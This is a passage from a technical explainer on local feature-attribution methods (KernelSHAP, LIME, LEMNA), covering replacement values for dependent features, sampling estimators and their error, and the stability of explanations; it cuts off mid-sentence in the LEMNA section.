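LIME gives a mask less weight the more words it removes, whereas KernelSHAP gives the most weight to masks that keep very few or nearly all features and the least to those that keep about half. A mask that keeps one feature has the same weight as a mask that removes one, even though it is much further from the original input. The gap between the highest and lowest weights grows with the number of features. With ten features, a mask that keeps five has 1/70 of the weight of a mask that keeps one. Masks that keep very few or nearly all features are the most informative about single features because they show what a feature does almost alone and what it does when almost everything else is present.

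KernelSHAP's scores account for the whole change in output between an input with every feature removed and the original input. The empty mask therefore matters as much as the full one, so KernelSHAP is not local in LIME's sense.

The result also requires a regression with no penalty and no limit on the number of features. Covert and Lee note that the public SHAP software allows a lasso penalty. This shortens the list of scores, but the scores are no longer exactly Shapley values. The scores are also only estimates when the software samples the masks.

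Two versions of SHAP use the model's internal structure to reduce the number of queries. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), follows the branches of decision trees to compute exact Shapley values without evaluating every set of features. Deep SHAP calculates Shapley values for small components of a neural network and combines them by passing them back through the layers, as in DeepLIFT, a white-box method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input. The combined scores can depend on how the network is built. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a network that computes x₁x₂x₃ by multiplying x₁ by x₂ and then multiplying the result by x₃. They calculate that Deep SHAP gives the three inputs scores of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, although each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

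### Do people divide credit this way?

Lundberg and Lee assumed that a good explanation should match the one given by people who understand the model. Besides the 30 people who divided the sickness score, they recruited 52 to divide the winnings in a story about three men answering a set of questions. The men earned money according to the highest score any of them achieved. They got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so they had $5 to share. Lundberg and Lee reported that people's answers agreed much more strongly with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

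This is weak evidence for Shapley values. The paper reports only the most common answer to each question, not how many people gave it. In the sickness example, the symptoms are interchangeable and the total is 2, so any rule that treats them alike and divides the whole total gives each symptom 1. People can reach that answer without thinking about orders of arrival. In the story, the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. Dividing the money in proportion to correct answers gives $2.78, $2.22 and $0, which round to the same whole-dollar amounts. In a later test in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, 34 people were asked to divide a 60-point rise in disease risk between fever and cough. The most common answer was again an equal split, which was also the simplest answer.

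Studies with less symmetrical examples found larger departures from Shapley values. de Clippel and Rozen asked people with no stake in the outcome to divide money among three recipients, given the value of every possible group. In their main version, the average answers fitted a weighted average of the Shapley division (about 37%) and an equal split (about 63%). The Shapley weight was about one and a half times as large when the question was about the musicians, which would split the $900 into roughly $355, $300 and $245. People also tended to give something to a recipient who added nothing to any group and so had a Shapley value of zero.

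d'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, varied how much each player could earn alone, which was always zero in the earlier games. In two experiments with 75 and 74 people, participants gave these solo earnings far more weight than the Shapley value does. In four of the games, nobody chose the Shapley division.

These two studies are about fair pay, and people may think differently about symptoms and predictions. Still, they weaken the claim that Shapley values match a general human sense of credit. The participants in SHAP's own tests knew how the output depended on the inputs before they divided it among them. Someone who uses SHAP on a neural network sees only the scores, so the tests give no evidence about whether those scores help people understand an unfamiliar model.

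## What to put in place of a removed feature when features are dependent

v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are kept. An analyst usually computes it by replacing the other features with values from the data and averaging the resulting outputs. If the features are related, as height and weight are, the replacement values may not fit the kept ones. The SHAP paper defines v(S) using replacement values that fit the kept features, but its software uses values that may not fit them. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about which version is right.

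### Three meanings of independence

Critics often say that LIME and SHAP assume independence, but they can mean three different things.

The altered inputs may ignore dependence between features, where the value of one feature tells you something about another. LIME for tables ignores this dependence completely because it draws every feature separately. KernelSHAP takes the values of all the removed features from one row of the training data, so those values fit each other. But it picks the row without regard to the kept features, so it can combine an adult's height with a toddler's weight. According to Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, picking the row this way is the only step at which KernelSHAP assumes independence.

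Drawing whole rows gives different results from drawing each feature separately. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a model that multiplies two features, which are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The model's average output is 0.5 over whole rows, but 0.25 if each feature is drawn separately. For the input (1, 1), each feature's Shapley value is 0.25 with whole rows and 0.375 with separate draws.

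Critics may instead mean that the surrogate ignores interactions, since LIME and KernelSHAP both fit an additive surrogate with no interaction terms. Interactions are a property of the model and are separate from dependence in the data. Fever and cough interact in the sickness score even if they occur independently in the population, and a model that adds height and weight has no interaction even though the two are related. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch, 2022) uses a surrogate with extra parameters for groups of features. This surrogate gives an interaction index for each pair as well as the Shapley values. For fever and cough, the index is the −8 that SHAP splits between their two scores. With 20 features, allowing interactions only between pairs leaves 210 parameters instead of more than a million. The analyst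 still has to choose replacement values for removed features.

Finally, critics may mean that each coefficient is estimated without regard to its neighbours. LIME and KernelSHAP fit their coefficients together, but the regression does not use information about which features are adjacent. Reordering the bytes in the feature list would reorder their scores without changing the values. LEMNA links adjacent coefficients with a fused lasso, but this does not make the altered inputs more realistic.

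### From the definition to the software

Lundberg and Lee start from a conditional expectation and simplify it twice. Here x_S denotes the kept values and X_R denotes the removed features, which are treated as random.

1. v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]. This is the average output when the removed features come from their distribution given the kept ones, which is conditional replacement.
2. v(S) ≈ E[f(x_S, X_R)]. If the features are independent, the condition makes no difference and can go. The removed features now come from the data without regard to the kept ones, which is marginal replacement.
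3. v(S) ≈ f(x_S, E[X_R]). If the model is also linear, its average output equals its output at the average input, so a single query with the removed features at their means is enough.

KernelSHAP normally uses the second formula. *shapr* notes that almost all other packages for Shapley values also compute only the marginal version.

Either simplification can change the scores. For example, the linear one changes the score of x₁ in the model f = x₁² when x₁ has a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) and equals 1 in the input. The average output is 1, the same as the output for this input, so marginal replacement gives x₁ a score of 0. Replacing x₁ with its mean gives an output of 0, so x₁ gets a score of 1 instead.

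### Two correlated features

A model that uses only the first of two features, f = x₁, shows the effect of assuming independence. Both features are standard normal, their correlation is 0.8, and both equal 1 in the input. Given only that x₂ = 1, the expected value of x₁ is 0.8.

| Features kept | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
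| both | 1 | 1 |

With marginal replacement, x₁ contributes 1 in either order and x₂ contributes nothing, so the scores are (1, 0). With conditional replacement, x₁ contributes 1 if it is added first but only 0.2 if it is added second, averaging 0.6. Similarly, x₂ contributes 0.8 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, averaging 0.4, so the scores are (0.6, 0.4).

The marginal scores measure how the output depends on the model's inputs. Changing x₂ would not change the output, so x₂ scores zero. The conditional scores measure how much an observer could learn about the output from each value. Someone who knew only x₂ would raise their estimate of the output from 0 to 0.8, so x₂ is informative even though the model never uses it.

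If the correlation is ρ, the conditional scores are 1 − ρ/2 and ρ/2, so two nearly identical features get almost equal credit. The scores also depend on which features the analyst lists. If the analyst left x₂ off, x₁ would score 1.

### Conditional estimates and the causal objection

Aas and colleagues accept the SHAP paper's definition and treat marginal replacement as a poor approximation to it. They argue that v(S) should be the best guess at the prediction given only the values of the features in S. The guess that minimises the expected squared error is the conditional expectation.

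Aas, Jullum and Løland tested their own estimators on simulated data for which they could calculate the conditional Shapley values. In one test, with ten skewed features and a model built from decision trees, KernelSHAP's average error was 1.182, compared with 0.199 for their best method. With three normally distributed features and a linear model, KernelSHAP did worse than all the alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05. They also explained a model of mortgage default with 28 features, which they sorted into 12 groups. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk most under their method and lowered it most under KernelSHAP.

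Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) that the conditional expectation is the wrong definition. They distinguish, as causal inference does, between observing a value and setting it. Observing that x₂ is high suggests that x₁ is high too, but setting the model's second input to a high number does not change its first input. A model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the real things they describe. To measure the effect of the kept inputs, one should therefore set them and let the others vary as they normally do, which is marginal replacement. On this view, KernelSHAP already computes the right quantity, and better estimates of the conditional expectation would make its results worse.

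In their main example, which resembles the one above, two binary features are always equal and the model uses only the first, yet conditional replacement gives each of them half the credit. The uniqueness theorem does not prevent this, because v does depend on the second feature.

Janzing and colleagues also ran simulations, with the opposite result. On linear models, marginal scores came much closer than conditional ones to the contributions they took as true, which were each feature's coefficient times its value minus its mean. For a linear model, these contributions are the marginal Shapley values. Aas and colleagues likewise took the conditional Shapley values as the truth. Both sets of simulations therefore measure how well a method estimates the quantity the researchers already preferred, and can't be used to determine which quantity is better.

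Sundararajan and Najmi add an example in which conditional scores have the wrong sign. The model is 100x + y, and the data contain the rows (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often. The score for y is about +16 at the input (1, 0) and about −8 at (1, 1), although raising y always raises the output. This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so y = 0 indicates a high output.

Another of their objections applies to both kinds of replacement. If a model adds two independent features, each equal to 1 or 2, the features can get different scores at the input (2, 2) even though the model treats them alike. This happens when 2 is rarer for one feature than for the other. Janzing and colleagues reply that the feature with the rarer value is further from its average and so contributes more to an unusual output. The reply is sound as long as the reader wants a comparison with the average.

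Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to compare the input with a single baseline, an approach they call Baseline Shapley. Features the model doesn't use then always score zero, and the analyst can choose a baseline that suits the question. For a rejected loan applicant, the baseline could have the same age as the applicant, so that age scores zero and only features the applicant can change get credit. However, the analyst has to justify the baseline, and sometimes there is no obvious choice.

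### Staying near the data

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend conditional replacement on different grounds in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. Marginal replacement creates unrealistic inputs by combining values from unrelated records. A model can behave differently on these inputs, so an explanation based on them can misrepresent its normal behaviour.

They used an outlier detector to demonstrate the problem. In 99% of the data, all 20 features were noisy copies of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five features copied the opposite value. The detector found these outliers with perfect accuracy, so a good explanation should give those five features the five highest scores. Explanations using marginal replacement failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level.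 Those using conditional replacement failed far less often. Marginal replacement can splice a row of zeros with a row of ones, creating a contradictory row that the detector also flags as an outlier. It therefore compared the real outliers with artificial ones.

This test is fairer than the earlier simulations because the expected answer comes from how the data were generated rather than from either formula. It still favors conditional replacement, because an outlier here is defined as a row that breaks the usual dependence between features.

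Their other main experiment is harder to interpret. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when only the person's sex changed. The new network made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5% of the data. The average marginal score for sex fell to zero, but the conditional scores stayed similar. Frye and colleagues conclude that marginal replacement can hide a model's dependence on sex.

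The causal argument suggests another reading, in which the new network now gets the same information from related features instead of the sex entry. The marginal score then correctly shows that deleting the entry would change little, and the conditional score that sex is still informative about the predictions. The conditional score cannot show whether the network uses sex directly, because two models that agree on all realistic inputs get the same conditional scores.

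### Choosing by purpose

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on what they are for. Marginal scores are "true to the model" and suit someone who wants to know how a particular model works, while conditional scores are "true to the data" and suit someone who uses the model to study the world.

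Their first example is a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. For each applicant, they replaced up to ten features with their averages, starting with the highest-scoring one. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the marginal scores than when they followed the conditional scores. This result was almost guaranteed because the model was a logistic regression, which is linear in the log odds, the scale on which they measured the change. In such a model, a feature's marginal score is the amount by which the log odds fall when the feature is set to its average. The test also assumes that one feature can change while the others stay fixed, which may be impossible for a real applicant.

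In the second example, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, using real gene measurements from leukaemia patients. They fitted a lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a related group and ignore the rest. Conditional scores spread the credit over the group and recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did. But the researchers got similar results from marginal scores when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over related features. That took seconds, while estimating the conditional scores took six hours. Someone explaining another person's model can't do this, because it requires training a new model.

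*True to the Model or True to the Data?* also concludes that marginal scores are best for most uses of explainable AI. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that this takes the model out of its context of use, making its effects on real populations harder to assess. The census experiment supports the objection, since the marginal score for sex was zero while the predictions hardly changed. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) goes further and advises against Shapley values except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Chen and colleagues reply that having two versions is not a flaw if each has its proper use.

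Choosing between marginal and conditional replacement according to the purpose of the explanation is more defensible than preferring one in all cases. Conditional replacement can credit an input the network ignores, so it is unsuitable for an engineer who wants to know which inputs the network uses. An auditor checking whether predictions follow a sensitive attribute needs more than marginal replacement alone. In either case, the scores need to be labelled with the replacement method, because a reader who sees only "SHAP value: 0.4" cannot tell whether the model uses the feature or the feature is merely correlated with one that it uses.

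Grouping related features can make the choice of replacement less important. Aas and colleagues cluster features by their correlations and add up the scores within each cluster. In the two-feature example, the pair scores 1 with either kind of replacement. In the mortgage case, however, the two methods still disagreed about most of the 12 groups.

### Estimating the conditional distribution

Marginal replacement needs only a sample of data, but conditional replacement needs the distribution of the removed features given the kept ones, which differs for each set S. The simplest approach, using only the rows that match the kept values exactly, fails for continuous features. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if every value in the input is unique, the only matching row is the input itself. The first feature added then gets all the credit, so averaging over all orders gives every feature the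 same score, regardless of the model.

Aas and colleagues proposed several alternatives:

- Gaussian: assume that the features jointly follow a normal distribution, and estimate their means and covariances from the data. The removed features then have mean μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹(x_S − μ_S), where μ stands for means and Σ for covariances. In the two-feature example this is 0 + 0.8 × (1 − 0) = 0.8.
- Gaussian copula: convert each feature to a normal scale according to its rank, apply the Gaussian method, and convert the results back. This allows for skewed features but still assumes a normal pattern of dependence.
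- Nearest neighbours: weight each training row by how close it is to the input on the kept features, then take the removed values from the rows with the most weight. The analyst has to choose a width, as in LIME. A very large width gives every row the same weight, which is marginal replacement again.

The neighbour method worked well with up to about three kept features. With more, few rows are close on all of them, and the Gaussian and copula methods did better. Aas and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two approaches, and this combination gave the error of 0.199.

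Generative models can learn more complicated patterns. Frye and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them, together with a second network that estimates those numbers from the kept features alone. They also tried regression, in which a network learns to predict the model's output from the kept features. Its prediction serves as v(S), so no replacement values are needed. On images of handwritten digits, the mean squared error was 0.0448 for marginal replacement, 0.0257 for the generative model and 0.0121 for regression. Regression also needed about a tenth as many queries as the generative model. But a new regression network has to be trained for each model being explained, whereas one generative model can be reused for all models that use the same data.

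Regression is usually most accurate with a separate fit for each set S, which means 16,384 fits for 14 features. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, reduced the computation with TabPFN, a network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. It can make predictions from a new table without further training. On an abalone dataset with eight features, its error was 3.3% lower than that of the best earlier method, and it took about 4 minutes on a graphics processor and roughly 12 hours on an ordinary processor.

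The table compares marginal replacement with one version of TabPFN on four of the paper's datasets. The error is the average squared difference between the model's output and the estimate of v(S). This error cannot reach zero because the kept features do not fully determine the output.

| Dataset | Features | Average correlation of numerical features | Error, marginal | Error, TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
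| Abalone, numerical features only | 7 | 0.89 | 8.679 | 1.135 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.35 | 0.196 | 0.125 |
| Wine | 11 | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.144 |
| Adult (census) | 14 | 0.06 | 0.041 | 0.029 |

Marginal replacement does worst where the features are most strongly correlated. But TabPFN is not a safe default, because on the wine data it barely improved on marginal replacement. Even its best version had an error of 0.129, compared with 0.071 for a regression based on decision trees. The explained model was a random forest, whose output changes in jumps, and TabPFN does better on smooth models. Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only marginally worse where it is not the best method, which understates the gap here.

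*Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025) offers a quicker way to approximate conditional scores. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) derives confidence intervals for a feature's conditional importance over a whole dataset, but not for single predictions. According to the same paper, recent releases of TreeSHAP use marginal replacement by default. The older version was meant to account for dependence, but in the ten-feature test of Aas and colleagues its error was 1.181, almost the same as KernelSHAP's.

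### Fixed replacement values

An analyst who has no suitable data, or wants to make fewer queries, can replace a feature with the same value every time. Sarpong and Commey list zeros, population means and blurred images among the common choices. Each gives a single baseline, so a feature that the model ignores scores zero. A feature also scores zero if its real value equals the replacement, however much the model depends on it.

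| Replacement | Typical use | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | word counts, bytes | Zero can be a meaningful value. A word count of zero just means that the word is absent, but a zero byte can be part of an instruction. |
| Mean | tables of numbers | The mean may be an impossible value, such as half a fever, and a row of means may resemble no real case. |
| Grey patch | images | The patch adds edges that were not in the photograph and changes little where the image was already grey. |
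| No-op instruction | program code | Compilers often use no-ops to fill the space between functions, so a network may treat them as a sign that a function is about to start. |

A no-op works best as a replacement for a whole instruction. It seems a natural way to remove code because it is an instruction that does nothing. But on processors whose instructions vary in length, replacing one byte of a longer instruction with a no-op can change how the processor decodes the following bytes. The altered input then differs from the original in more than the feature the analyst meant to remove.

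A fixed replacement value ignores the kept features, so it does not solve the problem of dependence between features. An analyst can repeat the attribution with a second plausible value to see which scores depend on the choice. If a byte scores highly when replaced with zeros but not with no-ops, the score may reflect the model's response to the zero more than the importance of the original byte. Removal tests, which check an explanation by removing the high-scoring features, also need a replacement value and so have the same problem.

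## How many queries are needed and how much the answer varies

Once the analyst has chosen the replacement values, the exact Shapley values are fixed, but computing them takes 2^M masks. A window of 200 bytes from a program has 2^200 masks, or about 1.6 × 10^60. Evaluating them at a million per second would take about 5 × 10^46 years. Marginal replacement adds to the work because each v(S) is then an average over many rows of data.

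In practice, the analyst queries the model on a few hundred or a few thousand randomly masked versions of the input and estimates the scores from the outputs. A second run on the same input draws different masks, so it gives somewhat different scores.

### Sampling orders

Permutation sampling averages each feature's credit over a random sample of the orders of arrival instead of all of them. The empty and full masks are the same in every order, so each further order of 200 bytes takes 199 queries and gives every byte one more credit value to average.

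For the patient with fever and cough, a single random order gives fever a score of either +5 or −3. Both are 4 away from the true score of 1, so the average over n random orders has a standard error of 4/√n, which is 0.4 after 100 orders and 0.2 after 400. The error of most sampling methods shrinks at this rate, so halving it takes four times as many queries.

### Sampling masks in pairs

In permutation sampling, each output affects the credit of only two features, the one just added and the one added next. KernelSHAP's regression uses every output to estimate all the scores. The sampled version draws masks with probability proportional to their KernelSHAP weights, then fits an unweighted regression to the outputs, with the usual constraint on the sum of the scores. If the model were additive, M − 1 suitable masks would give the exact scores, so the sampling error comes from interactions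 between features.

Covert and Lee reduced this error by querying each mask together with its complement, which keeps exactly the features that the mask removes. In the patient's case, the complement of "fever only" is "cough only". A regression on the first mask alone gives scores of 5 and −3, while a regression on the pair gives the exact scores, 1 and 1. On four datasets, ordinary KernelSHAP needed 2.5 to 13.7 times as many samples as the paired version to reach the same error, with an average of about 9 times.

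Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explained why pairing works so well. They proved that Shapley values depend only on the differences between each mask's output and its complement's. One way to see this is to combine an order with its reverse. If feature i joins the set P in the original order, it joins all the features outside P ∪ {i} in the reverse order. Its two credits add up to

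[v(P ∪ {i}) − v((P ∪ {i})ᶜ)] − [v(P) − v(Pᶜ)]

where ᶜ marks the complement. Whatever a mask and its complement have in common cancels out. In an unpaired sample, this common part adds noise to the scores. Pairing makes the regression fit it separately.

*Shapley Values* (2025) proves that pairing benefits KernelSHAP, but *Adalina* (2026) shows that, for the estimators it studies, pairing lowers the mean squared error only under a certain condition.

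### Estimating the error and the number of queries

KernelSHAP originally came with no error estimate. Covert and Lee found in experiments that its variance is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of masks, and used this to estimate the variance during a run. The program computes separate scores from several small batches of m masks, measures each score's variance across the batches, and multiplies it by m/n. This estimate is then used to calculate a confidence interval for each score.

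They suggest stopping when the largest standard deviation falls below 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The same ratio can be used to forecast the length of the run. If it is 3% after 1,000 masks, reaching 1% will take about 9,000. In their tests, the forecasts were somewhat too high early in a run and became more accurate later. The rule suits an analyst who cares about the largest scores, but two features whose scores differ by less than 1% of the gap can still swap places in the next run.

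### Leverage scores and a guarantee

KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities were heuristic. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) replaced them with leverage scores, which measure how hard it is to reconstruct one row of a regression from the others. They proved that a mask keeping s of the M features has a leverage score of 1/C(M, s). There are C(M, s) such masks, so all sizes are equally likely. Their method draws a size between 1 and M − 1, then a random mask of that size, and adjusts the weights so that the regression still estimates Shapley values.

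The two sampling schemes differ considerably for long inputs. For a 200-byte input, about 17% of KernelSHAP's masks keep or remove just one byte, compared with 1% under leverage sampling.

Leverage SHAP guarantees that, with probability 1 − δ, the surrogate's weighted squared error is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible if the number of queries grows as M log(M/δ) + M/(εδ). The squared error of the scores is then at most εγ times the sum of the squared scores, where γ is the variation that the best additive surrogate leaves unexplained divided by the variation it explains. The guarantee is therefore weaker for models with strong interactions.

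This formula shows how the number of queries grows with M, but it leaves out a constant factor, so it can't be used to calculate how many to make. For 200 bytes, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is 40,000 before that factor is applied. The experiments are more useful for planning. With ten queries per feature on a dataset about US communities, the mean relative squared error was 0.118 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the optimised version in the SHAP software and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. Pairing alone reduced the error by a factor of about four or more at every sample size tested.

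### The strongest estimators of 2025 and 2026

Newer estimators replace the additive surrogate with one that can represent interactions, then compute that surrogate's exact Shapley values. Regression MSR (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025, *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*) can use an ensemble of decision trees as the surrogate and then corrects for the trees' errors. OddSHAP, from Fumagalli and colleagues, fits only the part of the output that affects Shapley values.

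*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, November 2026) introduces a method of the same name that also chooses its masks as it goes. Its surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. At each step, the method queries the pair of masks that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values.

Rundel and colleagues compared seven estimators on 15 explanation tasks. The table gives the results of six of them on two tasks: a tree ensemble with 101 features, trained on crime data, and a language model classifying film reviews of 14 tokens. The error is the size of the difference between the estimated and exact scores, as a percentage of the size of the exact scores. (These are square roots of the squared errors in the paper.)

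| Estimator | Crime, 1,024 queries | Crime, 8,192 queries | Reviews, 1,024 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShapleyOG | 2.7% | 0.7% | 4.6% |
| OddSHAP | 5.7% | 1.2% | 5.3% |
| Leverage SHAP | 6.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Permutation sampling | 13% | 4.6% | 16% |
| KernelSHAP, unpaired | 18% | 5.7% | 7.3% |
| Regression MSR | 21% | 6.3% | 4.2% |

ShapleyOG had the lowest error overall at every number of queries, although other methods beat it on some tasks with 20 or fewer features. Regression MSR was the best on the reviews and the worst of these six on the crime data. But when Fumagalli and colleagues tested it on a crime task with 101 features, it did slightly better than Leverage SHAP at 11,126 queries. Its ranking evidently depends on the model and the set-up.

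ShapleyOG needs extra computing time to choose its masks, less than a minute for 1,024 queries but about 15 minutes for 8,192 queries on the larger inputs. It gave the lowest error for a given total time when each query took at least 0.1 seconds. At 0.01 seconds per query, OddSHAP was faster. A small network that classifies bytes usually takes less than 0.01 seconds per query, so OddSHAP or Leverage SHAP would suit it better.

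None of these results comes from a neural network with 200 inputs. Measuring the error requires exact Shapley values, which for dozens of features are available only for models such as tree ensembles. For a network with a long input, the analyst has to judge the error from the variation between runs.

### Why LIME's answers vary

LIME also draws its masks at random, and how much its answer changes between runs depends heavily on the input. A stable result on one input therefore doesn't show that the next will be stable. Zhang and colleagues ran LIME 100 times on a newsgroup post about encryption, and it chose "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" every time. It was also consistent over 50 runs on a model that imitated a criminal risk score, but on their synthetic data the chosen features changed from run to run.

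A narrow kernel increases the variation because most masks then have almost no weight. Suppose an image has 60 patches, each removed independently with probability 1/2, and a mask's weight halves with every patch removed. Then 1,000 masks are equivalent to about two equally weighted ones, using the usual formula for effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. If each removal lowers the weight by only 10%, they are equivalent to about 850.

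Theoretical results are consistent with this. Garreau and Mardaoui prove an upper bound on the number of samples LIME needs for images, which contains the factor e^(4/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. This factor is about 55 at a width of 1 and 6 × 10^27 at a width of 0.25. *GLIME* (2023) gives a bound with the same dependence on width and an additional factor of 2^(4d) for d features. Both bounds are far above what LIME needs in practice, so they show what makes LIME unstable but are no use for choosing a sample size.

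Feature selection can turn a small change in the data into a different explanation. The lasso first selects the feature most strongly correlated with the output. For example, two words might have true correlations of 0.30 and 0.29. With 1,000 equally weighted masks, each estimate is off by about 0.03, so the weaker word has the higher estimate in roughly two runs out of five. In LIME's text masks, the word selected first also picks up part of the other word's effect, so the other word may never be selected.

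Features compete in this way if the model relies on them about equally. Correlation in the training data does not necessarily make them compete, because LIME for tables samples each feature separately.

*S-LIME* (2021) uses a hypothesis test to decide how many altered inputs are needed for a stable selection, and works with selection methods other than the lasso. The test requires more queries, especially when features are nearly tied. In the example of the two words, separating them at the usual 5% significance level would take about 77,000 masks, compared with the LIME software's default of 5,000. Halving the gap would quadruple the number of masks needed. It is often more sensible to report that two features are tied than to run enough queries to separate them.

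### When the input is rounded: a controlled comparison

Variation between runs also matters when an analyst compares two explanations. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested how replacing a number with a coarser version affects SHAP and LIME explanations. He trained a random forest on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then kept the model fixed. Before each prediction, a wrapper replaced the person's age with the midpoint of its bin. He used 3, 5 or 10 bins, which either had equal widths or held equal numbers of people.

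Patel explained predictions for the same 120 people in every condition, producing 3,240 KernelSHAP explanations and 5,400 LIME explanations. He switched off LIME's own binning, which would otherwise have rounded age even in the control condition. He also ran both methods on the unrounded data with different seeds to measure how much the scores change when only the seed changes. The table gives the median change in the score for age as a multiple of this noise.

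| Bins | KernelSHAP, change ÷ noise | LIME, change ÷ noise | Predicted classes changed | LIME's median R² (0.545 unrounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59 | 3.2 | 5.8% | 0.544 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% | 0.543 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.544 |
| 3, equal numbers | 17 | 1.2 | 1.7% | 0.544 |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 1.0 | 3.3% | 0.544 |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% | 0.545 |

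KernelSHAP's score for age changed by more than the noise in all six conditions. With three bins of equal width, the median change was 0.0215, or about two percentage points of predicted probability. LIME's score changed by clearly more than its noise only with three bins, and only slightly more when the bins held equal numbers. LIME's scores also varied more from run to run, which makes a real change harder to detect, so this result does not show that LIME is more reliable.

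The R² in the last column is the share of the weighted variation in the model's outputs that LIME's surrogate explains. It hardly changed, even where the score for age did. LIME fits a new surrogate to each new set of outputs, and the fit can be just as good with a different coefficient for age. R² measures how well each surrogate fits its own data, not how closely it matches the previous explanation. R² rose to about 0.62 when Patel switched LIME's binning back on, but only because LIME was then fitting binned features.

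The change in KernelSHAP's scores is not necessarily an error either, because the method was explaining a slightly different input. Patel showed that, for KernelSHAP, explaining the forest with the wrapper is exactly the same as explaining the original forest with the ages rounded in both the input and the background data. The study covers one feature, one dataset and one model, so the multiples in the table may not hold elsewhere. Comparing changes with the variation between repeated runs is still useful in other settings, because without that comparison, all of LIME's changes would have looked like effects of rounding.

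### A procedure for checking stability

1. Fix everything except the random seed, including the replacement values, the kernel width and the version of the model.
2. Run the method five times, starting with about ten masks per feature. For 200 bytes, that makes 10,000 masks in total. If each v(S) is an average over 40 data rows, as in Patel's study, the model has to produce 400,000 outputs.
3. List the k features with the largest absolute scores in each run. For each of the ten pairs of runs, count the features on both lists and divide by k. With k = 10 and 200 bytes, chance alone would give an overlap of about 5%.
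4. Quadruple the number of masks, which should halve the spread of the scores, and repeat until the average overlap stops rising. If it settles at a low value, check whether the features around position k have nearly equal scores. A different k, or a note that they are tied, may solve the problem.
5. Average the scores over the final runs. Report each average with its standard deviation, along with the overlap, the number of runs and the number of masks.
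6. Report results for other kernel widths or replacement values separately, because more masks won't remove a difference caused by a setting.

Overlap alone can miss large changes in the scores. In Patel's study, the median overlap of the top three features was 100% in every condition, although the score for age had changed by up to 59 times the noise. Such a change matters to someone comparing the sizes of the scores, though someone who only wants a shortlist can ignore it.

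This check also differs from the robustness measured in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, which compares the explanation of an input with those of 20 slightly altered copies. Those explanations can differ because the model itself treats the copies differently.

### Why a stable answer can still be wrong

Adding masks removes sampling error but not errors that come from the method's settings. In the sickness example, LIME gave both symptoms a score of zero at one kernel width, and every run would give the same result because the fit used all four masks. Fixing the seed also makes the output repeatable, but only by hiding the variation between seeds. Patel points out that a method that returned the same list of scores for every input would be perfectly stable.

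## Fitting LEMNA to a sequence

LEMNA changes the surrogate, because more masks cannot correct one of the wrong form. Guo and colleagues designed it for security analysts, who can misread a piece of code because of one wrongly highlighted byte. Most users of image explanations need less precision, because a few wrongly highlighted pixels at the edge of an object do little harm.

### Two complaints about LIME

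The first complaint is that LIME may pick out a single word or byte when neighbouring elements of a sequence act together. In a review that calls a product "not worth the price", the word "not" is weak evidence by itself, because it also occurs in "not bad". An instruction in a compiled program likewise often spans several bytes. Guo and colleagues want the explanation to pick out the whole group. This complaint concerns the third meaning of independence discussed earlier, which is about how coefficients relate to their neighbours.

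The second complaint is that LIME treats the decision boundary, where a classifier switches from one class to another, as straight near the input. If the boundary curves sharply, a straight line is accurate only in a very small region, and many of LIME's altered inputs fall outside that region.

LEMNA uses a fused lasso for the first problem and a mixture regression for the second.

### Linking neighbouring scores

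A fused lasso is a regression that limits how much the coefficients may change along the sequence. If β₁, …, β_M are the coefficients of M features in order, LEMNA minimises the surrogate's error subject to

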